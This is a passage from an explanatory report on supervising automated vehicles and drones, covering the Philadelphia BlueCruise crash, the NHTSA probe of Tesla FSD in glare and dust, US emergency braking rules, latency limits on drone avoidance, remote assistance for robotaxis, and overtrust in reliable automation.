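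A low-resolution camera image from one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 ft (30 m) ahead, with what appears to be a person beside it. The camera software reported no threat, although nothing was blocking the lens. NTSB therefore thinks that the detection at 0.4 seconds came from the radar, and that the software may not have allowed emergency braking on radar data alone. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. It never braked, and the impact killed both men beside the stopped cars.

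Earlier detection would have greatly reduced the impact speed. If the Ford had begun braking at 7 m/s² two seconds before impact, it would have hit the Elantra at about 24 mph. Starting 0.4 seconds before impact would have slowed it only to about 64 mph. If the Ford had been traveling at 45 mph when it was 64 m away, its distance at the two-second mark, the same braking would have stopped it in less than half that distance.

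The Ford's speed also made its own systems less likely to prevent the crash. At 72 mph, the cruise control did not respond to the Elantra by design, a limit that did not apply at 45 mph. NTSB concluded that the warning and emergency braking would also have been more likely to help at 45 mph, because the Mach-E had performed well in lower-speed tests. Ford's speed-limit feature would not necessarily have kept the car to 45 mph, since drivers could leave it off or set it as much as 20 mph above the limit. The car's map also still listed the limit as 55 mph.

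NTSB could not establish whether the Genesis created a cut-out, because the stored data do not show when it changed lanes, so it is unclear how long the driver could see the Elantra. If the Genesis hid the Elantra until about two seconds before impact, even a sober, attentive driver could not have stopped from 72 mph, though such a driver might have braked or steered. NTSB named the driver's impairment and distraction as the probable cause, with her speed and Ford's poor integration of its speed-limit feature as contributing factors. The uncertainty about the cut-out does not weaken the finding on speed, because a driver at 45 mph would have had more time and needed much less road to stop.

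### Cameras in glare and dust

Unlike Ford, Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone for its driver-assistance features, including Full Self-Driving (FSD), which despite its name is a Level 2 system. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise, and that cameras should be enough for a car because people drive with their eyes. The first argument has some force, because a radar that reports bridges as obstacles can make a good camera system worse if the software cannot tell which sensor is right. The second overlooks crashes that happen because people cannot see.

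Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies only on cameras, so Tesla added software meant to detect degraded visibility and alert the driver. NHTSA began investigating in October 2024 after four crashes and later identified nine, including a fatal one in November 2023. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

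Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025, the company said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminated the problem with glare. NHTSA wrote in March 2026 that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

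Nine crashes among an estimated 2.4 million cars show that the failure happens, but its rate is unknown because nobody has published how far these cars drove in glare or dust. Nobody has published how similar cars with radar performed either. The true number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla told investigators that limits in its data kept it from identifying crashes consistently. Outsiders can check little of this because nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

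On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel considers whether to force one (Marquette, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reports in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) that NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests on 2 July, with a deadline of 12 August. They include requests for all the material behind an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us" and for Tesla's reasons for changing the degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow and removing its sound.

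The title "Radar Saves Us" looks damaging, but the Tesla document is not public. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case. Neither Tesla's answers nor a decision by NHTSA appears to be public yet.

### Whether two watchers are safer than one

Supervised automation relies on the idea that two watchers are safer than one. If the machine misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and the driver misses 1 in 100, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that both miss only 1 in 100,000. That is correct only if the misses are independent. In general,

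P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(driver misses, given that the machine has missed)

If the driver misses 1 in 4 of the hazards that the machine misses, both miss 1 in 4,000, which is 25 times as many. These figures are assumed, but 1 in 4 is plausible. On the Volvo test track, 28% of drivers hit the object when the car did not respond to it.

Even at a miss rate of 1 in 4,000, the machine and supervisor together miss fewer hazards than either would alone. But that rate is an average, and the machine misses some kinds of hazard much more often. If it misses half of all stationary cars on dark roads at high speed, and the supervisor misses a quarter of those, together they miss 1 in 8. A person driving without automation who missed only 1 in 100 would be much safer on such a road, even though the automation improves safety across all hazards.

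The misses overlap partly because the same conditions impair both watchers. The table compares typical sensors, and particular models can do better or worse.

| Condition | Driver's eyes | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlit obstacle at night | Poor beyond the headlights | Poor beyond the headlights | Good | Good |
| Low sun ahead | Poor | Poor | Good | Usually good |
| Thick fog or dust | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |
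| Stationary car far ahead | Hard to see that the gap is closing | Hard to measure distance | Hard to tell from a sign or bridge | Good within range |
| Obstacle behind a crest or another vehicle | No view | No view | Usually no view | No view |

Low visibility generally has little effect on radar, but it affects lidar more because fog and dust scatter laser light as well as daylight. Jalopnik suggests that low visibility has little effect on either sensor, which understates the effect on lidar.

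A camera-only car and its human supervisor have much the same weaknesses. When low sun blinds the cameras, the car signals for help from a driver who is facing the same glare. Radar recognises objects less well than a camera, but it complements a human driver better in glare or fog because it keeps working when the driver cannot see.

Drivers and radar both have trouble detecting a stationary car far ahead, but for different reasons. The driver cannot see the gap closing, while the radar can measure this but cannot identify the object as a car in the lane. In principle, each could supply what the other lacks. But drivers expect moving traffic and manufacturers set the software to avoid false alarms, so both the driver and the software need a lot of evidence before they respond to something so rare.

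Sensors outperform people in several ways. Distraction doesn't affect them, and they cover several directions at once. In the earlier example, even a driver with the most sensitive looming threshold could perceive closing speed only within 142 m, but radar can measure it from well beyond that distance. Software can begin braking within a fraction of a second. People, however, are better at interpreting a scene. A driver who sees the car ahead swerve at 3 a.m. can guess that something is in the road before seeing what it is.

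In Philadelphia, the driver's failure and the car's were connected, although their immediate causes differed. Alcohol and a phone probably explain the driver's inaction, while the car failed because its camera did not recognise the Elantra. Darkness made the Elantra harder for both to recognise, and driving at 72 mph gave both less time to respond. The driver was also relying on the car to watch the road, so she was least prepared to act when it failed. Even in perfect light, that reliance would have made her more likely to miss what the car missed.

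It also matters whether the person or the machine is the backup. Automatic emergency braking on its own backs up a human driver, whereas a Level 2 system does the driving and relies on the person as backup. NTSB cites studies in which emergency braking and collision warnings reduced crashes, but also a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that found no further reduction from adding Level 2 automation. The IIHS study compared Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 automation to similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. The models dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. Still, the result suggests that machines are better than people in the backup role.

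### What US law requires of emergency braking

The Mach-E comfortably passed the safety tests of its day, but those tests were run well below motorway speed. For a stopped car ahead, the US government's rating programme tested warnings at up to 45 mph and automatic braking at up to 25 mph. IIHS also tested at up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP at up to about 50 mph. Euro NCAP's cut-out tests go up to 56 mph, but the vehicle they reveal is moving, which makes it easier for radar to pick out.

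Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, sets much higher requirements. It requires both collision warnings and automatic braking in new light vehicles weighing up to 10,000 lb. The table combines the requirements that NTSB and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* describe.

| Obstacle | Speed | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, including a stationary one | Up to 62 mph | Avoid a collision |
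| Vehicle ahead, including a stationary one | 62 to 90 mph | Brake automatically, with no minimum reduction in speed |
| Pedestrian | Up to about 45 mph | Brake automatically, by day and in darkness |

The requirements for vehicles ahead also apply at night with low beams on. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The standard also includes tests intended to limit false braking and requires the car to alert the driver to certain malfunctions.

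A car that met the standard would have had to avoid the Elantra in Philadelphia if it was traveling at 45 mph, but at 72 mph it would only have had to brake. It could technically have complied by starting to brake 0.4 seconds before impact and hitting the Elantra at about 64 mph. Such a late response is less likely than the wording suggests, because a car that can stop from 62 mph must already detect stationary vehicles from some distance. NTSB calculated that a car braking as hard as a dry road allows needs at least 146 ft (45 m) to stop from 62 mph. A car traveling at 74 mph that braked just as hard from the same distance would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph, a speed that people usually survive. The standard would be stronger if it required cars traveling faster than 62 mph to slow down by a minimum amount.

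The car industry has opposed the automatic emergency braking standard from the start. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, asked NHTSA to reconsider, and its president predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". NHTSA's revised rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), clarified the warning signals and corrected a pedestrian test but kept the main requirements. The alliance went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review.

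On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking requirements by two years. Large manufacturers would have until 1 September 2031 instead of 2029, and small-volume manufacturers until 1 September 2032 instead of 2030. Jacob's *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* reports that 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests. Both BlueCruise crashes happened in those conditions. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that NHTSA argues manufacturers need more time to fix these weaknesses, while safety advocates call the delay unnecessary.

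The test results support both positions, since they suggest that many cars would fail the standard today and that drivers cannot rely on emergency braking in the conditions where they most need a backup. The 2029 and 2030 deadlines remain in force unless NHTSA issues a final rule, although some headlines described the extension as settled. The standard covers only new vehicles, so many drivers who supervise automated systems will keep driving cars that never had to meet it.

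## Drones and remotely supervised vehicles

The stopping-distance formula for cars also applies to drones. In an example with assumed numbers, a drone flies at 15 m/s (34 mph) and can brake at 6 m/s², so braking alone takes 18.75 m. If its own computer responds in 0.1 seconds, the drone travels 1.5 m before braking and needs about 20 m in all. If a remote operator takes a total of 1.25 seconds to spot the obstacle on a screen and send a command, the drone needs 37.5 m.

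If a remote operator first sees the obstacle at 20 m, the drone is little more than a metre from it when braking takes effect, and hits it at over 14 m/s. To stop in time, the drone would have needed to be flying at less than 10 m/s.

### How delay limits a drone's speed

Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, worked out how fast a robot can safely fly among obstacles when its sensors take time to respond, a delay they call perception latency. They assumed that the robot is in a hurry, so it dodges sideways without slowing down. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, give the resulting speed limit for a stationary obstacle as

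v_max = R / (t + 2·√(s/a))

where R is the distance at which the drone detects the obstacle, t the latency, s the distance it must move sideways and a its sideways acceleration. The drone accelerates over the first half of the sideways move and brakes over the second, which takes 2·√(s/a) seconds. It must finish before it has covered the distance R.

The table applies the formula to a drone that detects an obstacle at 2 m and must move 0.8 m sideways. The three sensor latencies come from the 2019 work. Mandaokar and Rinner calculated the speeds for those sensors at an acceleration of 10 m/s². The other figures follow from the same formula, and the remote person's 1.25 seconds comes from the example above.

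| What responds | Latency | Top speed at 10 m/s² | Top speed at 200 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event camera | 7 ms | 3.49 m/s | 15.0 m/s |
| Stereo camera | 17 ms | 3.43 m/s | 13.9 m/s |
| Single ordinary camera | 26 ms | 3.38 m/s | 13.1 m/s |
| Remote person | 1,250 ms | 1.10 m/s | 1.45 m/s |

For a drone of modest agility, the fastest sensor raises the speed limit by only 3% over the slowest, because the sideways move alone takes more than half a second. Latency matters more for a drone that can accelerate at 200 m/s², about 20 times gravity. A remote person reacts so slowly that making the drone more agile hardly raises the limit. Detecting the obstacle from farther away helps in every case, because the limit is proportional to the detection range R.

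The formula slightly overestimates what quadrotors, the common drones with four rotors, can do, because they have to tilt before they can accelerate sideways. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) extends the calculation to include the time this takes.

An event camera has low latency because each pixel reports a change in brightness as soon as it happens, whereas an ordinary camera records whole pictures at fixed intervals. In the 2019 experiments, a quadrotor with an event camera dodged objects that people threw at it. Slides by Scaramuzza and Gallego (2019) give a top speed of 3.5 m/s and a detection rate of 100 times a second. Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza (2020) developed the method further in *Dynamic obstacle avoidance for quadrotors with event cameras*, arguing that existing drones, with reaction times of tens of milliseconds, were too slow for fast-moving objects.

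Stationary obstacles are in one respect harder for an event camera, because when the drone moves quickly, the whole scene shifts across the sensor and nearly every edge produces events. Bhattacharya, Cannici and colleagues (2024) describe their method in *Monocular Event-Based Vision for Obstacle Avoidance with a Quadrotor* as the first to avoid stationary obstacles using only a single event camera.

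Mandaokar and Rinner used radar instead, because cameras work poorly in darkness and smoke. Their drone carried a car-grade radar and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The drone took 75 milliseconds from first detecting an object to issuing the command to dodge. Processing each radar frame took only about 14 milliseconds of that, and the drone spent most of the rest waiting for the software to determine that it needed to act. The dodge itself then took another 0.33 seconds.

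For a moving object, they calculate the distance at which the drone must begin to respond:

d = s + v·(t + t_evade)

Here v is the closing speed and t_evade is the time needed to dodge. At 14.6 m/s, the highest closing speed in the flights, and with s again 0.8 m, the drone must respond while the object is at least 6.7 m away. A remote operator's delay of 1.25 seconds increases that distance to 24 m.

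The drone avoided the ball in all 20 tethered flights indoors and all 39 free flights outdoors, some while hovering and some while flying forward at up to 5 m/s. The 39 outdoor successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. A ball flying through open air is also easier for radar to pick out than a branch among other branches. The radar's position estimates were fairly rough, with average sideways errors of up to 0.93 m in a separate series of 300 throws, so a drone using it needs space around it.

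Aircraft can be farther apart and approach each other faster. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) reports flight tests in which a camera-only system avoided other aircraft at closing speeds of up to 144 km/h (40 m/s). At that speed, the aircraft would get 50 m closer in the 1.25 seconds a remote person takes to respond.

### Wires

All these calculations assume that the drone can detect the obstacle at distance R. Wires are dangerous because the distance at which the drone can detect them can be very short. A wire 1 cm thick at 20 m spans an angle of 0.0005 radians, or about 0.03°. A camera that spreads 1,920 pixels evenly across 80° has 24 pixels per degree, so the wire is about 0.7 pixels wide in the image.

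A pixel containing part of a wire records a blend of the wire and whatever is behind it. The blend is still darker than the surrounding pixels when the background is bright sky, so software can look for a long row of such pixels, but the wire may be impossible to tell apart from trees or buildings. Movement makes the wire even harder to detect. If the drone pitches forward at 30° per second during a 10-millisecond exposure (assumed figures), the image of a horizontal wire smears across about seven rows of pixels and becomes much fainter.

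The wire fills a whole pixel only within about 14 m. The drone in the first example needs 20 m to stop from 15 m/s, so it has to recognise the wire while the wire is still thinner than a pixel. Dodging sideways takes less room than stopping, but it does not help if the wire stretches across the drone's path.

A drone with two side-by-side cameras may still be unable to measure its distance from a horizontal wire. Stereo software estimates distance by comparing where an object appears in the left and right images, but every part of the wire looks the same, so the software cannot tell which points match. It can measure the distance to a vertical cable more easily.

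The human eye is sharper than this camera. Normal eyesight can resolve details of about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree), or about 60 pixels per degree. To match that, the camera would need 4,800 pixels across its 80° field of view. The wire spans 1.7 arcminutes at 20 m and one arcminute at 34 m. People can often detect an even thinner dark line against a clear sky, because detecting a line depends on its contrast and is easier than resolving fine detail.

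A person who can see the wire may still not know how far away it is. By the looming formula, a drone flying at 15 m/s gets within 7 m of the wire before the wire's apparent thickness grows at 0.003 radians per second, the lowest rate people can perceive. That is half a second before impact. Someone aboard an aircraft would therefore have to rely on other cues, such as the poles supporting the wire. A remote operator sees only the camera's video, and compression tends to remove faint, thin details like the wire.

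### What a remote operator loses

Human vision covers roughly 180° from side to side, but the example camera covers 80°. The operator can't see an obstacle approaching from outside the picture without turning the camera or the vehicle. A wider lens shows more, but it spreads the same pixels over a larger angle, which makes wires even harder to see.

Depth is harder to judge on a screen because both eyes see the same flat picture, without the small differences between the two eyes' views that help people judge nearby distances. The operator also can't feel the vehicle move and often can't hear it, so they may miss the sound of a failing motor.

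The video link adds its own delay. The vehicle captures and compresses each picture, the network carries it, and the operator's computer displays it. The operator's command then has to travel back. If the video is 0.3 seconds late, a drone flying at 15 m/s is 4.5 m ahead of where the operator sees it.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the remote staff of self-driving vehicle companies, cites research by Neumeier and colleagues (2019) suggesting that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A single limit can only be a rough guide, because the effect of a delay depends heavily on speed. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 6 m at 45 mph but only 27 cm at 2 mph.

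Delay also makes ordinary steering harder, even with no obstacle in sight. In a simplified model, an operator corrects a vehicle's sideways error, e, in proportion to what the screen shows:

de/dt = −k·e(t − τ)

Here k is how strongly the operator corrects and τ is the total delay, including the operator's reaction time. Because the picture is old, the operator keeps correcting after the vehicle is back on course. The vehicle begins to overshoot when k·τ exceeds about 0.37, and its swings grow when k·τ exceeds about 1.57. With k at 2 per second, the operator overshoots once the delay passes 0.18 seconds and loses control once it passes 0.79 seconds.

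Steering half as strongly doubles both limits, so an operator can cope with delay by correcting gently, or by making one correction and waiting to see its effect. Both methods need time, which an operator has on an open course but not when an obstacle appears suddenly. A varying delay is harder to handle than a constant one because the operator cannot learn how long to wait.

### Watching from the ground and from the cockpit

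An operator who watches the drone directly avoids the video delay and can see more of its surroundings. But the operator sees the drone and any obstacle from the side or from behind, often from hundreds of metres away. A drone 35 cm across spans only three arcminutes at 400 m, so the operator may see just a dot and be unable to tell which way the drone is facing.

Judging the gap between the drone and an obstacle is especially difficult. The two eyes' views of two objects differ by an angle of approximately

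b·(1/d₁ − 1/d₂)

where b is the distance between the eyes and d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the objects. Suppose the eyes are 6.5 cm apart and the smallest difference a person can perceive is 20 arcseconds, or a third of an arcminute (assumed figures). At 50 m, the observer can tell that a tree is farther away than the drone if it is at least 4 m behind it. At 200 m, even a tree 40 m behind the drone seems equally far away. The observer can still use other cues, such as which object hides the other, but may learn this only when the drone disappears behind a branch.

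In clear weather, pilots of crewed aircraft have to look out for other aircraft and keep away from them, a principle known as "see and avoid". This works badly with drones, which are small and hard to see. Suppose a light aircraft flies at 60 m/s (134 mph) towards a hovering drone 35 cm across. The drone spans one arcminute at about 1,200 m, 20 seconds before impact, and four arcminutes at 300 m, five seconds before impact. Its image's growth rate reaches 0.003 radians per second at 84 m, 1.4 seconds before impact.

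An aircraft on a collision course also lacks the movement that usually attracts attention. If both aircraft hold steady speeds, the other one stays at the same point in the pilot's windscreen instead of drifting across it, as it would if it were going to miss. It looks like a stationary speck until it begins to loom. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of its gaze, so the pilot has to look in almost exactly the right direction during those few seconds. Drones are also rare, and people miss more of what they rarely encounter, as the dashboard-camera experiments showed for road hazards.

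Systems such as ViSafe can search the whole camera image continuously, which makes them a promising replacement for see and avoid. However, a successful demonstration does not show how often they miss an aircraft in ordinary use.

### Supervising several drones at once

Automation lets one person supervise several drones, which saves staff but can leave that person with very little to do. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues studied this in a four-hour simulation, reported in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Participants supervised four drones, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*. They chose areas for the drones to search, labelled targets as hostile or friendly, and ordered the drones to fire on hostile ones. Depending on the condition, the system needed their input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

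The researchers filmed the participants and found that they were distracted almost half the time. Some read, checked their phones or got up for a snack. The simulation required input only 5% of the time, but participants typically spent 11% of the time interacting with it. Their ability to stay focused on the task declined over the four hours, but their reactions to events generally became faster, perhaps because of practice.

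The participant with the highest score was attentive for most of the session. The runner-up scored only 1% less despite being distracted for almost a third of it, because he regularly switched his attention back to the drones. Four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction in a boring job by switching attention efficiently.

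That conclusion fits a job in which most events can wait. A target that needs a label will usually still need one a minute later, but a drone flying towards a wire needs an immediate response. The results also come from a small group of top performers, who may be unusually good at judging when to look back. *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, an MIT thesis on a similar task, found that people who paid more direct attention performed better. However, keeping busy helped operators find and destroy targets but interfered with the automation's ability to track them.

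Even an operator who never gets distracted can look closely at only one drone at a time. In an example with assumed numbers, an operator looks at each of four drones for three seconds in turn. If one drone fails without an alert at a random moment, there is a one in four chance that the operator is already looking at it. Otherwise, the operator takes up to nine seconds to get to it. Across both cases, the average wait is 3.4 seconds. A drone flying at 15 m/s travels about 50 m in that time, before the operator begins to respond. One person can therefore supervise several drones safely only if the drones avoid sudden obstacles by themselves.

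### Giving advice instead of driving

Most companies that run driverless cars and trucks favor remote assistance over remote driving. In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a communications link, so every delay affects control. In remote assistance, the vehicle drives itself and a person responds to its requests for help, for example by confirming that a road is closed or suggesting a way around a parked truck. The vehicle can slow down or stop while it waits, so the response can take several seconds.

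Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its remote staff can only give information or advice. If nobody answers a request, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox and May Mobility described similar arrangements. Waymo's letter to the senator gives the most detail. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars continuously. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends an agent a question and keeps driving itself while it waits, and in most cases it resolves the question before the agent replies. It can also reject or delay a suggestion, as one car did when a cyclist was about to enter the path an agent had proposed.

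Tesla allows its remote operators more control. They can drive the car directly as a last resort, but they can take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. With a total delay of 1.25 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car stops in about 7 m from 10 mph, compared with about 59 m from 45 mph. The low limit removes most of the danger of remote driving, though a pedestrian can still be closer than 7 m. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car at 2 mph from a fast road onto the shoulder, but says it has never used the tool outside training.

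The delays that companies reported to the senator's office vary considerably. A dash means that the office's report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | — |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | — |
| Nuro | 200 ms | — |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | — |
| Zoox | — | 333 ms |

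Aurora and Tesla provided neither figure. Markey's office argues that delays like these could make advice out of date, and criticises Waymo for employing about half of its agents in the Philippines. Waymo replies that the route through the network matters much more than physical distance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km/s, so a distance of about 12,000 km accounts for roughly 60 of the extra 100 milliseconds. But an extra tenth of a second matters little if an agent takes several seconds to study the scene. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

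Bad advice is a more serious concern than slow advice. The companies say their vehicles would ignore a dangerous suggestion, but the senator's office describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car's own check is most useful against physical dangers its sensors can confirm, such as the cyclist. When the car requests help because it cannot interpret the scene, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

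Remote assistance also does not protect against silent failures, because a car cannot request help with an obstacle it has not detected. Waymo says it does not design these requests to help avoid collisions in real time. The software has to avoid them on its own, which at least means not relying on a distant person to notice a hazard and act within a second or two.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Nobody could supervise 43 cars the way a Level 2 driver supervises one, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the agents as overseeing the fleet. The ratio is feasible because few cars need help at once. If each car asked for advice once an hour and each request took 30 seconds (assumed figures), an average of 25 agents would be busy.

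The same staffing could fall short if many cars needed help for the same reason, such as a power cut that turned off a city's traffic lights. If 300 cars asked at once, 70 would get an agent immediately and the last would wait two minutes. Waiting is safer than driving on without help, but a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, as the stationary cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia were. How well remote assistance works therefore depends partly on where a vehicle can wait.

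All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their vehicles receive help, so outsiders cannot judge how much they depend on it. Waymo argues that the number of requests reveals little about its software, because the car often asks when it could proceed anyway. That is a good reason to publish how often advice changed what a car did, which would be more informative. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its helpers are acceptably safe together. Calling the helpers drivers obscures a real difference in who controls the brakes, but he is right that the car and its helpers need to be assessed together. In March 2026, Markey's office announced that he would introduce legislation on delay, on the location and qualifications of remote staff, and on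 reporting.

### Where drones differ from cars

A drone has more ways to escape than a car. It can climb over an obstacle as well as go around it, and a quadrotor can stop and hover while it waits for advice. Hovering does not block a lane, but it drains the battery. Fixed-wing drones cannot hover, so they have to circle in clear air while they wait.

Needless braking also does less harm in a drone than in a car. A small drone carries no one and seldom has another aircraft close behind it, so its designers can let it respond to weaker evidence. Mandaokar and Rinner set their drone to dodge 1.5 seconds before a predicted collision, although it needed only about 0.4 seconds to respond and move. A car that swerved or braked that readily would be dangerous in traffic.

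Because nobody is aboard a drone, its operator can sacrifice it to protect people, for instance by landing it in a river, but anyone underneath is still at risk if it fails suddenly. A car that loses power can usually roll to a stop. A quadrotor that loses all power at a height of 50 m hits the ground in just over three seconds, at about 70 mph if air resistance is ignored, and neither its software nor its operator can slow the fall.

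## How reliable automation produces too much trust

A driver whose car has braked correctly for two years has good reason to trust it. But in those two years the car probably never met a stationary car in its lane on a dark motorway, so the driver has learned little about how it would handle one. Drivers can therefore trust a car too much even when they reason sensibly from everything they have seen it do.

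### What it means to trust a machine

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is a behavior. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. A driver who trusts a feature may still leave it off, for example because using it takes more effort than it saves.

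People can trust automation too little or too much. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See add two measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when the automation's ability changes. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment rather than the system as a whole. A BlueCruise driver could judge the car's overall reliability correctly and still have poor specificity. For example, a driver who doesn't know about the cruise control's 65 mph limit for responding to stationary vehicles will trust it as much at 70 mph as at 60.

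Ordinary experience can make drivers' trust less specific to the situations a system can handle. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) describes a simulator experiment by Itoh (2012) in which some drivers expected adaptive cruise control to brake for a car that had already stopped. Itoh suggested that they had learned this from repeatedly watching the system slow down behind cars that were coming to a stop. The two situations look much the same to a driver but are very different for a radar.

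### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system fails on average once every m miles, at random. The chance of driving d miles without a failure is

P(no failure) = e^(−d/m)

The table applies this to a driver who covers 10,000 miles, with assumed failure rates.

| The system fails once every | Chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 miles |
|---|---|
| 3,300 miles | 5% |
| 5,000 miles | 14% |
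| 50,000 miles | 82% |
| 500,000 miles | 98% |

If a system fails once in 50,000 miles on average, about 82% of drivers will see no failure in their first 10,000 miles. From that record, a driver can rule out only failure rates above about one in 3,300 miles, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one in 50,000 would take about 150,000 miles without a failure. At 12,000 miles a year, that is more than twelve years of driving, and the manufacturer will probably change the software many times in that period.

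A clean record is even less useful for telling a good system from an excellent one. Suppose a driver begins by thinking it equally likely that the car fails on average once every 50,000 miles or once every 500,000, a tenfold difference in risk. After 10,000 miles without a failure, the probability of the worse rate has fallen only from 50% to 46%.

The manufacturer can judge the system's reliability much better than a single driver can. If 100,000 cars each cover 10,000 miles, the same rate of one failure per 50,000 miles produces 20,000 failures. Anyone who collects data from the whole fleet can find out how often the system fails and where, provided the cars record the failures.

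The formula assumes that failures are equally likely on every mile. Real failures cluster in conditions such as darkness or low sun, so a driver who commutes by day may go many miles without a failure and then face a much higher failure rate on one night journey.

### The job that automation leaves

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) sets out the best-known argument that automation can make the human's job harder. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not work out how to automate, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

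Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Bainbridge points to the skill of judging finely how hard to act and when. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Takeovers are also likely to happen in abnormal conditions, which call for more skill than usual.

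The operator also needs to know what is going on. Bainbridge reports that plant operators who controlled the process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. An operator who must act at once has to decide with much less information. A driver who looks up from a screen at 74.7 mph may have two or three seconds to understand the situation, though a road is simpler to read than a chemical plant.

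In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge points out that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more information than the person can, and does so faster, the person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. She concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

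That claim is too strong for driving. A driver can see the obstacle through the windscreen, so does not have to check the car's calculations. But the driver usually cannot tell whether the software has detected it too, or when the car will brake. Skill loss also probably matters less for private drivers than for plant operators, as long as the drivers still drive by hand on other roads.

Two of Bainbridge's recommendations apply well to cars. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide it until it is out of control. A car that steers against a deflating tyre could hide the fault from its driver in the same way. She also argued that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. Airlines can train pilots in simulators, but buyers of partially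 automated cars usually get only a manual.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes how the field has treated people since Bainbridge. It argues that designers see human variability as a liability to control, even though few of their solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. Both BlueCruise crashes offer some support for this, because in each the driver just ahead of the Ford improvised a way around the stationary car.

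### Watching for half an hour

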